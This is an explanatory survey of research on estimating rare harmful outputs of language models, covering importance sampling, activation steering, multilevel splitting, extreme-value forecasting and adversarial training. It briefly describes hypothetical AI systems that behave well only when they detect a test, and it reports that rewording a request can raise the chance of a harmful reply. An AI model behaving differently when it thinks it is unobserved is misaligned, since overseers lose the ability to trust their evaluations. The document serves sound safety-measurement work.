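Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that a model can respond safely to a request once and harmfully when given the same request again. They gave five safety-trained language models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the training. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most probable word at each step, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

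Another language model judged which responses were harmful, so the harm counts are sensitive to its mistakes. If a judge mislabels one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, a test of this size will produce about one false alarm per request.

### Borrowing replies from a worse assistant

Counting failures is a slow way to measure a small probability. *Importance sampling* speeds it up by drawing replies from a different model, the *proposal*, which does the harm more often, and then correcting for the difference. If q(y | x) is the proposal's probability for reply y, then

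m(B | x) = average over replies y from the proposal of [ m(y | x) / q(y | x) ] × [1 if y is harmful, otherwise 0]

Suppose the assistant hands over the account in one out of 10,000 replies to some email, and the proposal does so in half of its replies. Each handover from the proposal then counts as 0.0002 of a handover. Among 500 replies from the proposal, about 250 are handovers, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001. Its standard error is about 4.5% of the true value. Sampling from the assistant itself would take five million replies to reach the same precision, and 500 of its replies would contain no handovers 95% of the time.

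Angell and colleagues build their proposal by *activation steering*. They compute the average difference between the model's internal values on safe and unsafe examples, and add it to the model's internal values as it writes. To keep the proposal close to the model they want to measure, they also mix the steered model with the original, and can switch back to the original after the first few words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

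Their estimates mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The gain is smaller than in the made-up example because real harmful replies vary, and some count for far more than others.

The result is an unbiased estimate, which is weaker than a guaranteed upper limit. The estimate is likely to be too low when the proposal misses a kind of harm. For example, if half of the assistant's harmful replies tell the thief the answers to the identity questions, but the steered version almost always hands over the account directly, the estimate will probably be half the true value, and nothing in the sample will show the error. The estimate is still correct on average over many runs, but only because an occasional run would include one of the missing replies and give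 it an enormous weight.

The comparison with ordinary sampling also can't confirm the smallest estimates. A single harmful response in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0003% to 0.056%, and Angell and colleagues leave out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful responses. One of their estimates for the model Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², far below any rate they could check.

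Finding a good proposal can be difficult. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that ordinary runs of a model produce a one-in-a-million event only about once per million runs, which leaves few examples to train a proposal on. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid needing a proposal by sampling only from the original model and regularly moving effort towards half-written replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

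Each of these estimates is for a request with fixed wording, but a thief can reword his request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Paraphrasing often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million for a request about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when the request asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently". So a low estimate for one email is poor evidence about another email with the same meaning.

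### Estimating a risk without finding a failure

If the inputs that cause failure are rare, a tester may search without ever finding one. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed estimating the probability of failure from the network's internal structure instead.

In the order-number example, suppose the bad assistant has eight internal signals, each checking one digit of the order number, and hands over the account when all eight are on. Each signal is on in about a tenth of emails. A tester who understands this mechanism can multiply the eight probabilities to get the correct probability of a handover, 10⁻⁸, without seeing an email that quotes 20418833.

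Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the features are independent. The proposal's example has 20 features, each active on 1% of inputs, so multiplying gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ that all are active at once. If the same 1% of inputs activated all 20, the true probability would be 1%. The estimate is therefore an extrapolation from ordinary behaviour, and it can be off by almost any factor if the features are not independent.

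A more systematic version works through the network layer by layer:

1. Attach a *catastrophe detector*, a second network that outputs 1 if the action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise.
2. Describe the inputs by a simple probability distribution, such as a multivariate bell curve.
3. Calculate the mean and covariance of the values in the next layer, and replace their true distribution with a bell curve that has the same mean and covariance.
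4. Repeat up to the last layer, and read off the probability that the detector outputs 1.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this framework has fundamental flaws and that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments. It also doesn't know how to build a catastrophe detector that catches every catastrophe and still allows a useful system to pass.

The approach is particularly interesting for systems that behave well only when they detect a possible test. Such a system would pass random tests, but once in a trillion cases it might misclassify a test as real use and so misbehave. A good enough estimator could detect that probability even though testers would never see the mistake. The estimate could be quite inaccurate and still distinguish this system from a harmless one, which would almost never cause a complicated catastrophe by accident.

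### How well do the estimators work?

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the first test of these ideas on language models. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code, and English and Spanish words. Each distribution picks every token independently of the others. The rare event was the model giving one particular token as its top prediction for the next token.

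They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model. Then they chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimator the equivalent of 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to find most of these events even once. They compared four estimators:

- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* makes input tokens more common if they push the model towards the target, treating each position separately.
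- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.
- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* splits the model's final internal values on each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 inputs into over four billion artificial ones.
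- *Gaussian Logit Difference* assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a bell curve, and calculates how often the gap would close.

Both kinds of importance sampling did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The random walk was the best method on larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them.

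Importance sampling doesn't work in every case, though. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, as importance sampling would require, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

The score Wu and Hilton used affects the ranking of the methods. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the penalty is p/q − log(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Penalizing underestimates more is sensible for safety. But an estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer estimating an unknown risk has no such probabilities to fit the formula to.

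Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and so gave an estimate of zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition never gave an estimate of zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest events. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their new method, which also works on internal values, was the most accurate on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better. A developer who fears missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer it, but its tendency to overestimate is only a pattern in these experiments, so its estimates aren't guaranteed upper limits.

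Parulekar and Liu also describe recent work by Wu and colleagues showing that estimates based only on a network's structure can beat random sampling, even for rare events. Those networks are wide and have random weights, which makes the mathematics much easier than for a trained language model. Nobody has yet shown the same for a long reply or a plan of action.

### Reaching the tail in steps

Parulekar and Liu's method uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. If 10% of inputs are slightly bad, 10% of those are worse, and 10% of those are terrible, then one input in a thousand is terrible. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models accessible only through prompts and responses.

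The method generates each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and using a second language model, the *surrogate*, to convert them into 40 tokens. The main measure of severity is response length, and a failure is a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes a lot of computation. The method sends 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest responses, and makes small random changes to these until it has 1,000 prompts whose responses are all at least as long as the shortest of those 100. It then repeats the process. For Qwen3-14B, after two rounds of keeping the top 10%, 39.4% of the prompts produced a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or about 0.4%. This took 2,800 prompts.

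With the same surrogate, the estimated failure rates for ten open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. GPT-5.4 failed on an estimated 1.3% of prompts at its highest tested reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an estimated 0.03% at high effort. These two commercial models generated text partly at random, so their figures include both failures on rare prompts and rare failures on ordinary prompts.

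Eshra and colleagues compared their method with ordinary sampling in four cases. In each case, their method's average over five runs was within the 95% confidence interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover. They also warn against reading their estimates, which are for an artificial distribution, as failure rates in deployment. Changing only the surrogate changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 60.

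Splitting works only if there are intermediate steps on the way to a failure. A response of 5,000 tokens may be a step towards one of 20,000, but the assistant that fails on one eight-digit order number behaves perfectly when an email matches only seven of the digits. Splitting would have to find the exact number by luck.

### Forecasting from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear during testing. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model responds harmfully, which can be tiny but nonzero. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

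Jones and colleagues' method assumes that −log of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries. A standard result about extreme values makes this plausible. Suppose the worst email in 100 leads to a handover with probability one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 with probability one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of emails then reduces −log of the probability by a third. The forecast probability of a handover from the worst email is 0.2% among 10,000 emails, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. In practice, they fit the law to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

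The researchers tested this forecasting method on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query counts they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

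This extrapolation has a good record, but Jones and colleagues don't attach confidence intervals to it. They checked it only for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, although they expect it to extend further. It assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they note that this may not hold if attackers adapt to the model.

Even without an attacker, the method can't predict a failure unrelated to the rest of the tail. A test of 1,000 emails would almost never include order number 20418833. The ten highest probabilities would then come from ordinary emails, and the forecast would be the same as for an assistant without the flaw.

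Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used importance sampling to estimate the risk for 30% of their paraphrased requests, then predicted from these estimates how bad the worst of the remaining 70% would be. The predictions were close, but the paraphrases in both groups came from the same model and often from the same original request.

### Training on the failures that testers find

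In *adversarial training*, developers search for inputs on which the system fails, add them to the training data with the right responses, and retrain the system. They repeat this until they find no more such inputs.

A failed search does provide some evidence. The Alignment Research Center suggests thinking of a *red team*, the people or programs that search for failures, as a process that generates inputs at random. By the rule of three, if 300 independent attempts by the red team fail, we can be 95% confident that the next attempt of the same kind has less than a 1% chance of success. The limit doesn't apply to a thief who uses another method, and Wu and Hilton note that defences against one search method generally transfer poorly to others.

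In 2018, Christiano explained why he thought a tester could not rule out further failures. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A tester who searches for a year finds 24. The people who later use or attack the system might spend a thousand times as long in total, and they would find ten more. The world is much more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce kinds of failure that the tester never thought of. A reader of his argument added that even if a tester found every failure, it would be very hard to know that they had.

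An early paper, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), says that preventing every catastrophic failure may be impossible with current techniques. It considers a developer who can have people check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions in deployment. Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, the paper proposes instead measuring the failure rate on examples designed to cause failures, and how hard it is to find a new failure with a given style of attack. These measures can show that one version of the assistant is harder to trick than another, but a patient thief can still get the account if finding a trick takes an hour instead of ten minutes.

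Later methods make the search easier by letting it change more than the input. *Latent adversarial training* looks for changes to the network's internal values that cause a failure, then trains the network to behave well despite them. Wu and Hilton observe that this can work even when inputs that cause failures are too hard to find. Christiano suggested similar imaginary attacks for verification. He noted that the search must be able to produce every failure that could really happen, but that if it has too much control over the network, it can cause a catastrophe in any system, however safe.

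Wu and Hilton also suggest training a model directly to lower its estimated probability of failure. This is almost the same as adversarial training when the estimate comes from importance sampling, which relies on finding inputs that cause failures. An estimate based on values computed inside the model could let the developer reduce a risk without having found an example of it.

Training against a measurement can also make it unreliable. Christiano warned that if developers repeatedly look inside a network for signs of failure and train them away, they may remove only the failures they can understand. He thinks that unless they trust their tools a great deal, they should treat the discovery of a catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. The support company's simple test has a similar limit. Once the company has trained the assistant on the emails that tricked it,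 the company can no longer use those emails to measure how often it fails and needs new ones.
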